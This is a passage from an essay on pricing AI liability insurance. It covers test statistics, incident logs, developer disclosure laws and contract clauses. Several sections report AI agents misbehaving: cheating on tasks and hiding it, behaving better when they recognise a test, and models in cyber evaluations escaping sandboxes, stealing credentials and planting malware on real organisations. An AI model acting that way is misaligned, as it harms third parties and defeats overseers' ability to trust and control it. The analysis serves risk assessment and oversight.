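Test settings can greatly change a model's score. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune article by Forlini (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a reasoning test with standard supporting tools and 99.9% with more powerful ones. OpenAI also published a cybersecurity score for an older model at a reasoning level that customers could not buy. If a deployer copies a developer's best score into its insurance application, it may be describing a different system from the one it runs.

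The choice of test cases can have a similar effect. About 15% of the lender's conversations lead to a new repayment plan. Suppose the lender had instead devoted half of its 3,000 runs to such conversations, and found five errors there and one in the other half. The overall rate would still be six in 3,000. But if the insurer weighted each half by its real share of conversations, it would expect about 427 harmful errors a year instead of 800. Testing difficult cases more heavily is sensible, as long as the report gives their results separately.

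Graders make mistakes too. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable at detecting agents that cheat on a task. The problem is worse when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good conversations would produce about 30 false alarms in the lender's test, five times the number of real errors, so a person has to check the flags. Finding errors the grader missed is harder. If specialists reread 300 unflagged conversations and found nothing wrong, there could still be nearly 30 errors among the 3,000. Efroni addresses this difficulty by building detectable ways to cheat into the tasks. The lender could similarly mix 100 conversations with known errors into the set and report how many the grader caught.

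### From a test result to a price

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that combines test results with other facts about the applicant:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is how often one happens per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Their product is the expected loss. Three other factors then raise or lower this figure to account for the system's safeguards, the deployer's industry and accumulation risk.

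The lender's test found six harmful errors in 3,000 realistic runs, a rate of 0.2%. Over 400,000 conversations this comes to 800 errors a year. Conversations are the right unit here because the agent can misinform a borrower in any of them, whether or not it changes a repayment plan. Most of these errors will never lead to a claim, since borrowers may ignore them, catch them or accept an apology. If one in 200 leads to a paid claim, and the insurer pays an average of $15,000 on each, the expected loss is:

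400,000 × 0.002 × 1/200 × $15,000 = $60,000

But the test was only a sample, so six errors in 3,000 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 0.07% to 0.44% (the 95% confidence interval). Even if every other assumption is right, the expected loss could be from about $22,000 to $131,000. A test ten times as large that found 60 errors would narrow the range to about $46,000 to $77,000. For a policy of this size, the larger test may well be worth its cost if simulated conversations cost only a few cents each, though grading them would cost extra.

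Suppose the insurer then takes 15% off because the lender can restore wrongly changed plans within hours. It adds 20% because financial regulators may investigate a lender's mistakes, and 10% because other policyholders run the same model. The adjusted figure is $67,320. The formula's last step allows only for profit, but an insurer also has expenses. If profit and expenses together make up a third of the premium, the price is about $101,000.

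An insurer can easily count the same safeguard twice. The lender's filter was on during the test, so the 0.2% rate already reflects it, and a further discount for the filter would be a mistake. The discount for restoring plans is legitimate because the test measured how often the agent made errors, not how quickly staff could repair them. Likewise, the insurer should add 20% for the sector only if the $15,000 average leaves out the cost of investigations.

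The weakest number in the calculation is the assumption that one error in 200 leads to a paid claim. If one in 50 did, the expected loss would be $240,000, and if one in 1,000 did, it would be $12,000. That range is wider than the one due to sample size. This is the main criticism that Joerg Proeve, a former insurance executive, makes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of every step from a test score to the frequency and cost of claims, and quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re's view that current evaluation methods "are not fit" for underwriting.

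The criticism is fair for now, but an insurer can do better than guess. Trout and colleagues point out that an AI failure often costs about as much as the same failure by an employee. The lender's call centre staff have presumably also given borrowers wrong dates and fees, and the lender's complaints records would show how many of those mistakes led to a payment. The comparison fails if an AI system repeats one mistake thousands of times, because the affected borrowers could sue together.

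### What zero errors would prove

Suppose the agent had made no harmful errors in 3,000 runs. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would achieve this about 5% of the time, so the result makes a rate above 0.1% unlikely. This is an example of the rule of three, a statistical shortcut which says that after *n* error-free runs, the upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*. At a rate of 0.1%, the lender would still expect 400 errors a year and a loss of $30,000.

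The clean result would also be almost no evidence about rare disasters. Suppose that once in a million conversations the agent sends a borrower's documents to a stranger, at a cost of $500,000. The lender should expect this about once every two and a half years, adding $200,000 to its expected yearly loss, more than three times the loss from ordinary errors. A test of 3,000 runs has only a 0.3% chance of catching it. Red teaming is better suited to such failures because the testers look for them, but it shows only whether a failure is possible, not how often it will happen. An access rule that makes the leak impossible is worth more to the insurer than either test.

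The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. If the lender repeated 30 cases 100 times each, it would have 3,000 runs but would know about only 30 situations. An agent that always got one unusual kind of loan wrong could pass every run if none of the 30 cases involved that kind of loan.

### How much models differ

Measurements from late 2026 show how much behaviour depends on the exact model and its settings. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same developer also varied widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated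 in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in the same month, in 18.6%.

These rates are less precise than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so an insurer should not charge more to cover it than to cover a model that scored 3%. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to developers. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for sampling error or a conflict of interest to explain.

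The ranking depends on which behaviour is measured. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and calculates a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model does not answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least, had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

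The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, though an underwriter could easily misread it as the share of all answers that are false. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives 177 wrong answers and admits ignorance or answers only in part on the other 123. A model that knows much less might answer 400 correctly and have a rate of 4%, which means 24 wrong answers. The second model would mislead fewer people, but it would also help fewer. Neither rate predicts how often the lender's agent will make errors, because the agent can look up a borrower's payment date instead of recalling it. The benchmark does give the underwriter a reason to ask what the agent does when the loan record has no answer.

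Scores from different versions of a benchmark are not comparable. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published in September, reported a score of 61 for the model on a general index. In October, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced several of the index's tests, the model scored 57. If two applicants deployed GPT-6 Astra but reported scores from different months, an insurer would see a difference between two identical models.

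### Why a good result can mislead

A deployer can make a mediocre system look good by testing it repeatedly and reporting only the best result. If the lender's agent has a true error rate of 0.2%, a test of 500 runs has a 37% chance of finding no errors. If the lender repeats the test five times, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one error-free result, which it could truthfully report. Only the rule that applicants must list every attempt would expose this.

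Developers' published figures can have a milder version of the same problem. Forlini found that on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI's announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, and later as 4.2% again. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate, and one benchmark specialist told Forlini that late changes are common. Still, a reader who saw only the 2% would have a figure that OpenAI had since replaced. Two Stanford researchers added that OpenAI's technical documentation for this test did not state the number of test items, which readers would need to calculate a confidence interval.

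The lender can prevent most selective reporting by writing down the test cases, the definition of an error and the number of runs before testing starts. It should still be free to experiment while it builds the agent. For those earlier trials, it need only give the insurer a short note of the faults it found and how it fixed them.

A system can also pass a test using methods that would not work in real use. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test tasks by finding information they would not have had in a realistic setting. The lender's agent might do the same if the test software stored the correct answers where the agent could read them. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its own counts of cheating during tests as minimums because its automated monitor may miss cases. A test can also be too short. Trout and colleagues note that a model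 that refuses a forbidden request at first may give in by the tenth message, so a one-question test would not catch this failure.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real customers. Some write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. Suppose the lender found such remarks in 1,000 of its 3,000 runs, and all six errors were in the other 2,000. The error rate in those 2,000 runs would be 0.3%, which implies an expected loss of $90,000 instead of $60,000. The lender could not be sure that recognition caused the difference, because the 1,000 conversations might have been easier. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, so a lack of remarks is only weak evidence that it didn't.

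Realistic test cases make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested, while names such as "Test Customer 12" make it easier. The best check is to grade a random sample of real conversations once the agent is in use, because then there is no test to recognise. If the error rate was 0.2% in simulation and is 0.6% in live use, the insurer should use the live figure. Deployers still need to test before launch, because real borrowers would suffer from errors found only in live use, and because live samples contain few of the attacks that a red team would try.

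Finally, an update can make any test result out of date, because a new version may be worse at some tasks. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on its general index but 14 points lower on one coding test, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. For a system that needs the full schedule, Trout and colleagues' suggestion of quarterly testing is reasonable, with an extra test when the model changes.

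Small tests cannot reliably detect even fairly large changes. Suppose the lender reran its test on a new version and found 15 errors instead of six. If the two versions were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. The lender should not dismiss the result as chance, because the best estimate is that the new version makes two and a half times as many errors. It should test more cases before it switches, and tell the insurer if it switches without doing so.

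### Incidents and near misses

Tests predict failures, and a log records the ones that happened. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, such as a financial loss, an injury or a leak of private data. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not, because a safeguard worked, a person stepped in or the deployer was lucky. If the lender's agent gives a borrower the wrong due date, it is an incident if the borrower pays a late fee as a result, and a near miss if the borrower notices the mistake and pays on time.

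A failure in a sealed test belongs in the test report, not the incident log. But tests do not always stay sealed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. When a test affects real people or systems, the deployer should log it like any other event.

Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than serious losses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents. About 79% involved either no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the complaints, and a language model labelled them. People are also more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones, so the true share of severe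 cases may be lower. The collection doesn't record how often agents succeed, so it can't show how often they fail.

A useful log entry would contain:

- when the event began, when someone noticed it and how
- the model version, settings and safeguards in use
- what the system received, what it did and which tools it used, with a copy of any outside web page or document involved
- how many people it affected, what it cost and what it could plausibly have cost
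- the cause, as far as the deployer knows it
- what the deployer changed, and the result of a new test

The copy of outside material matters because a web page with hidden instructions may change before an investigator sees it. The cost matters because public incident databases rarely include it, as Trout and colleagues observe. They also warn against stopping at an explanation such as "the chatbot hallucinated". A wrong fee could come from an outdated document, a badly written instruction or a borrower's attempt to trick the agent, and each needs a different fix. The entry should also record the deployer's own decisions, for instance if managers launched the agent despite a warning from its testers.

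If deployers wrote a full entry for every small event, insurers would have trouble finding the important ones. Staff at the lender rejected or corrected 600 of the agent's proposals in a year, and many of those would count as near misses. The lender could report the total and write full entries only for events that could have cost more than, say, $5,000, or that no safeguard caught. Small errors with the same cause should count as one event, since 300 wrong fees of $20 each add up to $6,000, which is over the threshold.

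The insurer can compare the log with the test results. The lender's test implies 800 harmful errors a year, but its log might contain only 30, because most borrowers who receive a wrong date will not complain. The insurer should therefore not use 30 as the number of errors, or take the gap as proof that the test was wrong. Paid claims are a better check. If the lender has 12 in a year when the calculation predicted four, either the error rate or the assumed rate of one paid claim per 200 harmful errors is too low.

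### Whether a duty to report discourages looking

If deployers must disclose test results and a bad result raises the premium, they may prefer not to test. This is a serious objection to a disclosure duty, because less testing would make AI systems more dangerous and leave insurers knowing less. Whether deployers test less depends largely on what insurers charge companies that have no results.

Suppose half of all lenders have agents with an error rate of 0.2% and the other half have agents with a rate of 0.6%. On the earlier assumptions, their expected losses are $60,000 and $180,000 a year. If the insurer charges untested lenders the average of $120,000, before expenses, a lender that suspects its agent is bad will avoid testing it. But a lender that expects a good result will test, because it would save $60,000. As these lenders leave the untested group, the average loss among those who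 remain rises towards $180,000. Once the insurer charges that much, a lender gains nothing by avoiding the test. A lender with a bad agent then has a reason to test it, repair it and test it again, because the repair could save $120,000 a year.

The argument works less well for small policies. A shop that pays $2,000 a year for cover will not buy a $10,000 test to save a few hundred dollars, and charging it the highest price would punish it for being small. The argument also assumes that a higher premium is the only consequence of a bad result, but many companies fear that claimants will use their records in court. Insurers may also be reluctant to receive test results. Proeve learned at a cyber insurance agency that an insurer which finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it may face a claim itself.

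Insurers should treat near misses more leniently than test results, because an employee can hide a near miss simply by not recording it. If an insurer raised the premium for every near miss, employees would soon record very few. It should raise premiums only for unrepaired faults and for patterns that point to a higher expected loss. A lender that reports no near misses in 400,000 conversations has probably not been looking for them, and an underwriter should ask how it would have noticed one.

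Medicine and aviation have found ways to learn from failures that people would rather hide. In the Closed Claims Project, anaesthesia specialists studied insurers' files on malpractice claims that had been settled or otherwise closed. Trout and colleagues credit the project with turning this pooled data into better practices, which helped to reduce deaths sharply and make insurance more widely available. Monitoring equipment was also improving at the time, so the project was not the only cause. Studying closed claims suits AI in one respect, because a company has less to fear from candour once its case is over. But malpractice claims can take years to close, and if AI claims took as long, the model involved would be long out of use by then.

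Aviation has a faster approach, in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone, but they cannot show how common it is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

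An insurer cannot copy this arrangement alone, because it both receives the reports and sets the premium. A deployer could instead send detailed accounts of near misses to an independent body that removes the deployer's name, and give its insurer the totals, the causes and any unrepaired faults. For incidents that harmed someone, the insurer needs the full entry with the deployer's name on it, because it may have to pay for them.

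## How deployers can get the facts from model developers

A deployer can test its own system and log its own incidents, but the company that trained the model knows much more about the model. The developer knows what its red team found, which faults other customers have reported, which filters run on its servers and when it plans to change the model. The lender in the earlier examples can discover that its agent misinforms borrowers in 0.2% of conversations, but not that the same model leaked documents at another company last month. An insurer that wants such facts depends on the developer to disclose them to the deployer, the insurer or the public.

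Few deployers can insist that model developers give them the facts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply most deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A deployer that buys finished software, like the furniture retailer with its chatbot, may have no contract with any of the three. CSIS reports that even large companies accept liability terms from developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because otherwise they would have to go without the most capable models.

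### What developers publish

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests it went through and the problems those tests found. A deployer can read it for free and attach it to an insurance application.

System cards sometimes contain early signs of trouble. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, pointed out in September that its earlier cards had described one model that talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another that searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. An underwriter whose customer lets an agent set prices would want to know about the price-fixing. But the lender can't learn from a system card or a benchmark score how often its own agent will get a payment date wrong.

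Two US states require developers to disclose some of this information for frontier models, the most capable ones. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen explains that developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and that a system card can meet this requirement. The report covers the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

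The intended uses and restrictions are probably the most useful part for an ordinary insurer. If the developer warns customers against using a model for financial advice, the lender's underwriter can ask how the lender prevents that use. The risk summaries are less relevant because they cover catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, those are risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A model could get one in ten payment dates wrong and cause far less harm than that.

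Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers also send the office a summary, about every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential too, so state officials could know about a dangerous model long before any deployer or insurer does.

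New York's RAISE Act will add a second set of reports from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The transparency reports have the same contents as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so one document should satisfy both states. New York has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* cites the governor's office, which puts it at 72 hours.

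The choice of regulator may matter more to insurers than the deadline, because the new office that will oversee the RAISE Act belongs to New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurance companies. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department could use these to make developers publish facts that deployers' insurers need, such as serious faults in a named model version.

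### Documents for builders and documents for deployers

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators, companies that build AI systems on a model, and deployers are entitled to different documents. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes the model's testing process and evaluation results. Only national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, are entitled to request it.

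The developer must prepare a second set of documents for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documents must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, while respecting the developer's trade secrets. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, accepted inputs and outputs, technical requirements and information about its training data, but not evaluation results.

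An ordinary deployer has no right to either set of documents. But if the finished system is high-risk, as a tool that ranks job applicants would usually be, the deployer has a right to instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must state the accuracy the supplier measured, the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could cause harm, and the human oversight it needs. An underwriter would find them more useful than the documents for builders, because they describe the whole system. However, the system's supplier must provide them, and it may know little about the model inside.

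Deployers will also have to wait for the facts about high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported both dates in July 2026. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

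So the lender's rights in Europe would depend on how it got its agent. If it built the agent from a rented model and runs it under its own name, the Act treats the lender as the system's provider as well as its deployer, so it can ask the model developer for the documents meant for builders. If it bought the agent ready-made, the software company can ask for those documents, and the lender has to persuade that company to share them.

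| Law | What the company must produce | Who can see it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Transparency report with each new frontier model | Everyone, with redactions | January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | State officials | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Transparency report with the same contents | Everyone, with redactions | January 2027 |
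| RAISE Act | Incident reports; a disclosure statement every two years | The state regulator | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation with evaluation results | AI Office and national authorities | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Documents on the model's abilities, limits and integration | Companies that build systems on the model | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Instructions for use of a high-risk system | Deployers of that system | December 2027 or August 2028 |

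### Claude's intrusions into real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The exercise was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

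One model, Claude Opus 4.7, took credentials from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. The third, an unreleased research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real.

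| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems. Nobody notices. |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts searching 141,006 test runs and finds three incidents. |
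| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and starts contacting the victims. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report. |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and revises its explanation of the others. |

An underwriter who renewed a Claude customer's policy on 1 July would not have known about any of this, although the first intrusion had happened about five months earlier. A stricter reporting deadline would hardly have helped, because Anthropic published within a week of starting its search, and the delay came from not searching sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that for third-party evaluations the company had generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests had finished. An insurer could have asked about this practice in the spring and learned that Anthropic might not notice a serious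 failure.

Insurers would also have wanted a reliable explanation sooner. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. In September, it concluded that the models had played down evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. The difference matters to customers' insurers because a model's recklessness could also affect customers who use it, whereas a badly configured test is the tester's problem. When Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures outside a simulation, but they would give an underwriter a reason to ask which version an applicant uses.

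Most customers were probably at little risk. The tested models ran without the filters against cyberattacks that normally come with Anthropic's released models, and Anthropic found that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. But some early-access partners use models with reduced filters. An insurer should therefore ask whether the applicant's access includes the developer's standard safeguards, which the deployer can check in its contract.

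No law required these disclosures. California's emergency office decided that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, and Mission Local (2026) adds that the law didn't cover the Anthropic incidents either. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 excludes safety evaluations of this kind and mostly requires reports of incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to cases of actual harm before passing the bill.

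Developers that report voluntarily can also decide what outsiders may examine. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident with the company's permission, but agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. They examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wider access to its records and to let its employees share confidential information.

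### Contract clauses

A deployer can ask for information that the developer doesn't publish. The following clauses would help most with insurance:

- The developer keeps a named model version available and gives 30 days' notice before it changes or withdraws that version.
- It promptly reports serious faults in that version, including faults that other customers found.
- It provides its test results for tasks like the deployer's, with the settings it used.
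- It keeps logs for an agreed period and releases them after an incident.
- It allows the deployer to share all of this in confidence with its broker, insurer and reinsurer.

Notice of changes is the easiest to get, since developers already announce many of them. Thirty days' notice would give the lender time to rerun its test of 3,000 conversations before the new version reaches borrowers. Test results are harder to get. CSIS cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re's finding that developers' contracts typically contain no performance warranties, so a developer is unlikely to promise a maximum error rate. It might still share a dated test report, since that would describe past results without guaranteeing future ones.

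Small deployers have a better chance of negotiating with the software companies between them and the developer. Many companies sell chat software, and they compete for customers. A seller with 500 lenders as customers can also negotiate one notice clause with the model developer and pass every notice on to all of them. The furniture retailer would benefit most from a clause requiring its chatbot supplier to report each change of model, along with any new test results.

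These rights are more useful for getting information than for getting compensation. If the lender pays the developer $20,000 a year and the developer fails to give the notice it promised, the usual liability cap would limit the lender's claim to $20,000.

A deployer with a contractual right to information also needs to use it. A British deployer that negotiated access to test reports but never asked for one would probably have failed to make the reasonable search that the Insurance Act 2015 requires. If the developer refuses to share something, the deployer should keep a record of the refusal and tell the insurer, so that the insurer can decide how much the missing fact matters.

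### Data sent straight from the developer to the insurer

With the customer's consent, a developer could send the insurer telemetry, meaning usage and safety data that its servers record automatically. Trout and colleagues propose this as the market's second stage, after a first in which auditors frequently inspect policyholders. Cyber insurers already get similar data from cloud companies.

Their list includes the model version, the volume of use, whether the developer's content filters are on, and how often they block a request. It also includes the tools an agent uses, how often it takes high-impact actions, and a summary of conversation topics. These data would let an insurer check several of the lender's answers without sending another form. If the lender reported 4,000 unsupervised plan changes a month and the data showed 5,200, the 30% increase would exceed the 25% threshold for notifying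 the insurer. The summary of topics could also show that conversations had moved into debt advice.

The greatest benefit may be in measuring accumulation risk. An insurer might have 2,000 policyholders, each with a $1 million limit. If the insurer can see from the data that 900 of them run the same model version, it knows that a single fault in that version could cost it up to $900 million. Without the data, it would have to rely on 2,000 separate answers, many of them out of date.

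But the developer sees only what passes through its servers. It can count the plan changes its model requested, but it can't tell which were wrong, which the loan software rejected, or whether staff read the ones they approved. A deployer that uses several developers' models would need a feed from each, and one that runs a downloadable model on its own computers would have none. The insurer would therefore still need the deployer's schedule and test reports.

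The proposed data are also almost entirely about the customer. An insurer would learn that the lender had switched off a filter, but not that the developer's own tests had found the filter unreliable. Developers may therefore accept telemetry more readily than other kinds of disclosure, and an insurer that gets it should not assume it has learned much about the model. The consent form should also limit how the insurer may use the data. Otherwise a deployer could reasonably fear that the insurer would record every irregularity to use as grounds for refusing a later claim.

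### Asking together

A developer can ignore one insurer's questions, but would find it harder to ignore the same questions from most of the market. Property insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire risks of electrical equipment. It set standards, tested products and certified those that passed. No law required the certificate, but Trout and colleagues report that insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to look for it, and building codes later relied on it.

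The arrangement solved a problem much like the lender's. A shopkeeper who bought a lamp did not have to question the manufacturer about its wiring, and neither did the shopkeeper's insurer, because a laboratory had already tested the lamp. A similar body could test each new model version for common business tasks and give every insurer the results. It would have to work much faster, because developers replace models within months, while a lamp design might stay on sale for years. It would need to test the version that customers use, with the same safeguards.

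Current AI standards do not go that far. Trout and colleagues compare four of them, including AIUC-1, which comes from the company where Trout works. Only AIUC-1 requires systems to reach set scores in tests, but it has no requirements for the developers of the underlying models. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, covers the supply chain, but mainly its cybersecurity. An insurer could require either certificate from every policyholder and still learn little about how a developer tests its models or handles incidents.

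Brokers could begin by sending each developer a single questionnaire. A developer that would otherwise get questions about the same model from 20 insurers would save time by answering once. If insurers went further and agreed to refuse cover to an uncooperative developer's customers, they could breach competition law. Competition for customers, which kept cyber insurers' checks light, would also tempt some insurers to break the agreement.

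### Excluding the supplier's failures

Insurers can also involve developers more bluntly, by no longer covering losses caused by developers' mistakes. To control accumulation risk, Trout and colleagues recommend that policies, for now, exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, such as false outputs, outages or defects that affect every user.

The exclusion could put pressure on developers if deployers demanded better terms in response. Suppose a faulty model update costs the lender $1 million. The insurer refuses the claim because the model caused the loss, and the developer pays at most $20,000, so the lender loses at least $980,000. To reduce that risk, the lender might prefer a developer that accepted more liability, or one that shared enough information for an insurer to cover its model.

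This works only if another developer offers better liability terms. CSIS found that Anthropic and other developers cap their liability on terms comparable to OpenAI's, so the lender would gain little by switching. Most deployers would probably keep the model and carry the risk themselves, and a small deployer might be unable to compensate the people it harmed. The developer would lose no sales and would have no new reason to disclose anything.

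The exclusion is also hard to apply. An investigator would need to see what the agent retrieved, its instructions and the model version to find out whether a wrong fee came from the model or from the lender's own documents. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same request on the model without the deployer's additions to see whether the error recurs. They concede that few claims would justify the expense, and that without the right logs the exclusion would only move the uncertainty from the policy to the claims process.

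An exclusion for losses where the model was at fault could discourage deployers from keeping logs. An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a deployer with no logs might be in a stronger position than one whose logs show that the model was at fault. An insurer that uses this exclusion should therefore require the deployer to keep logs.

The insurer's main reason for the exclusion is that one model failure could lead to thousands of claims at once, and better information about the model would not change that. But an insurer with that information could offer limited cover. For instance, it might pay up to $50 million in total for any one model failure, shared among all affected policyholders, but only for models whose developers report faults promptly and release logs after an incident. Developers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate, because their customers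 could buy cover that an uncooperative rival's customers could not.

### Insuring the developers themselves

An insurer that covered a developer directly could ask it for unpublished test results, incident records and evidence of how it monitors its models, and refuse cover if the developer didn't provide them. Some supporters of insurance as a safety tool hope that this would lead developers to disclose information that governments have not demanded.

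An insurer's threat to withdraw cover is weak if the developer can manage without the policy. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That is little protection for a company facing claims worth billions. CSIS gives no figure for Anthropic's cover, but reports that the company agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported limit, from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for AI model developers. While that remains true, developers have to plan for large losses without insurers, and the threat of losing a few hundred million dollars of cover has limited influence on them.

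Developers can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to cover its own risks. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored this, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform liabilities since the 2010s. A captive's underwriters work for the company they are assessing, so they have little reason to demand facts that the parent would rather not write down. Captives often pass part of their risk to ordinary reinsurers, which can ask their own questions, but a developer could avoid those questions by keeping all of the risk in the captive.

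Even if a developer's insurer is well informed, that may not help deployers. What a developer discloses in its insurance application normally stays with its own insurer, which may compete with the lender's insurer. The two insurers also want different facts. OpenAI's would worry about copyright suits, deaths and attacks on other companies, while the lender's wants to know how often the model gets a date wrong.

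The history of cyber insurance suggests that compulsory reporting has to come first. Schwarcz and Wolff recall that most early cyber policies covered only breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report those and so gave insurers at least some figures. They praise SB 53 for taking the same approach to AI. That example is weaker after 2026, when the law missed the most serious known incidents. But the underlying argument is stronger, because insurers learned about those incidents when everyone else did.

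*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers could make frontier developers more careful about catastrophic risks. The best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer for a few large developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each member would then have a financial interest in the others' safety and a reason to insist on seeing their records. Trout, too, thinks the market is unlikely to produce such an insurer unless governments make cover compulsory and bar developers from relying on pure captives, which insure only their owners. The insurer would also concentrate on catastrophes, so the lender's underwriter would still have to learn about wrong payment dates from the lender's own tests.

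## Trade secrets, security and lawsuits as reasons to withhold

Companies give three main reasons for keeping facts about their AI systems from insurers: a competitor might learn their trade secrets, a criminal might steal a list of the systems' weaknesses, and a claimant might use the records in court. These fears are reasonable and justify withholding particular documents, such as the text of a working attack, but an insurer can usually price a policy without those documents.

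### Trade secrets

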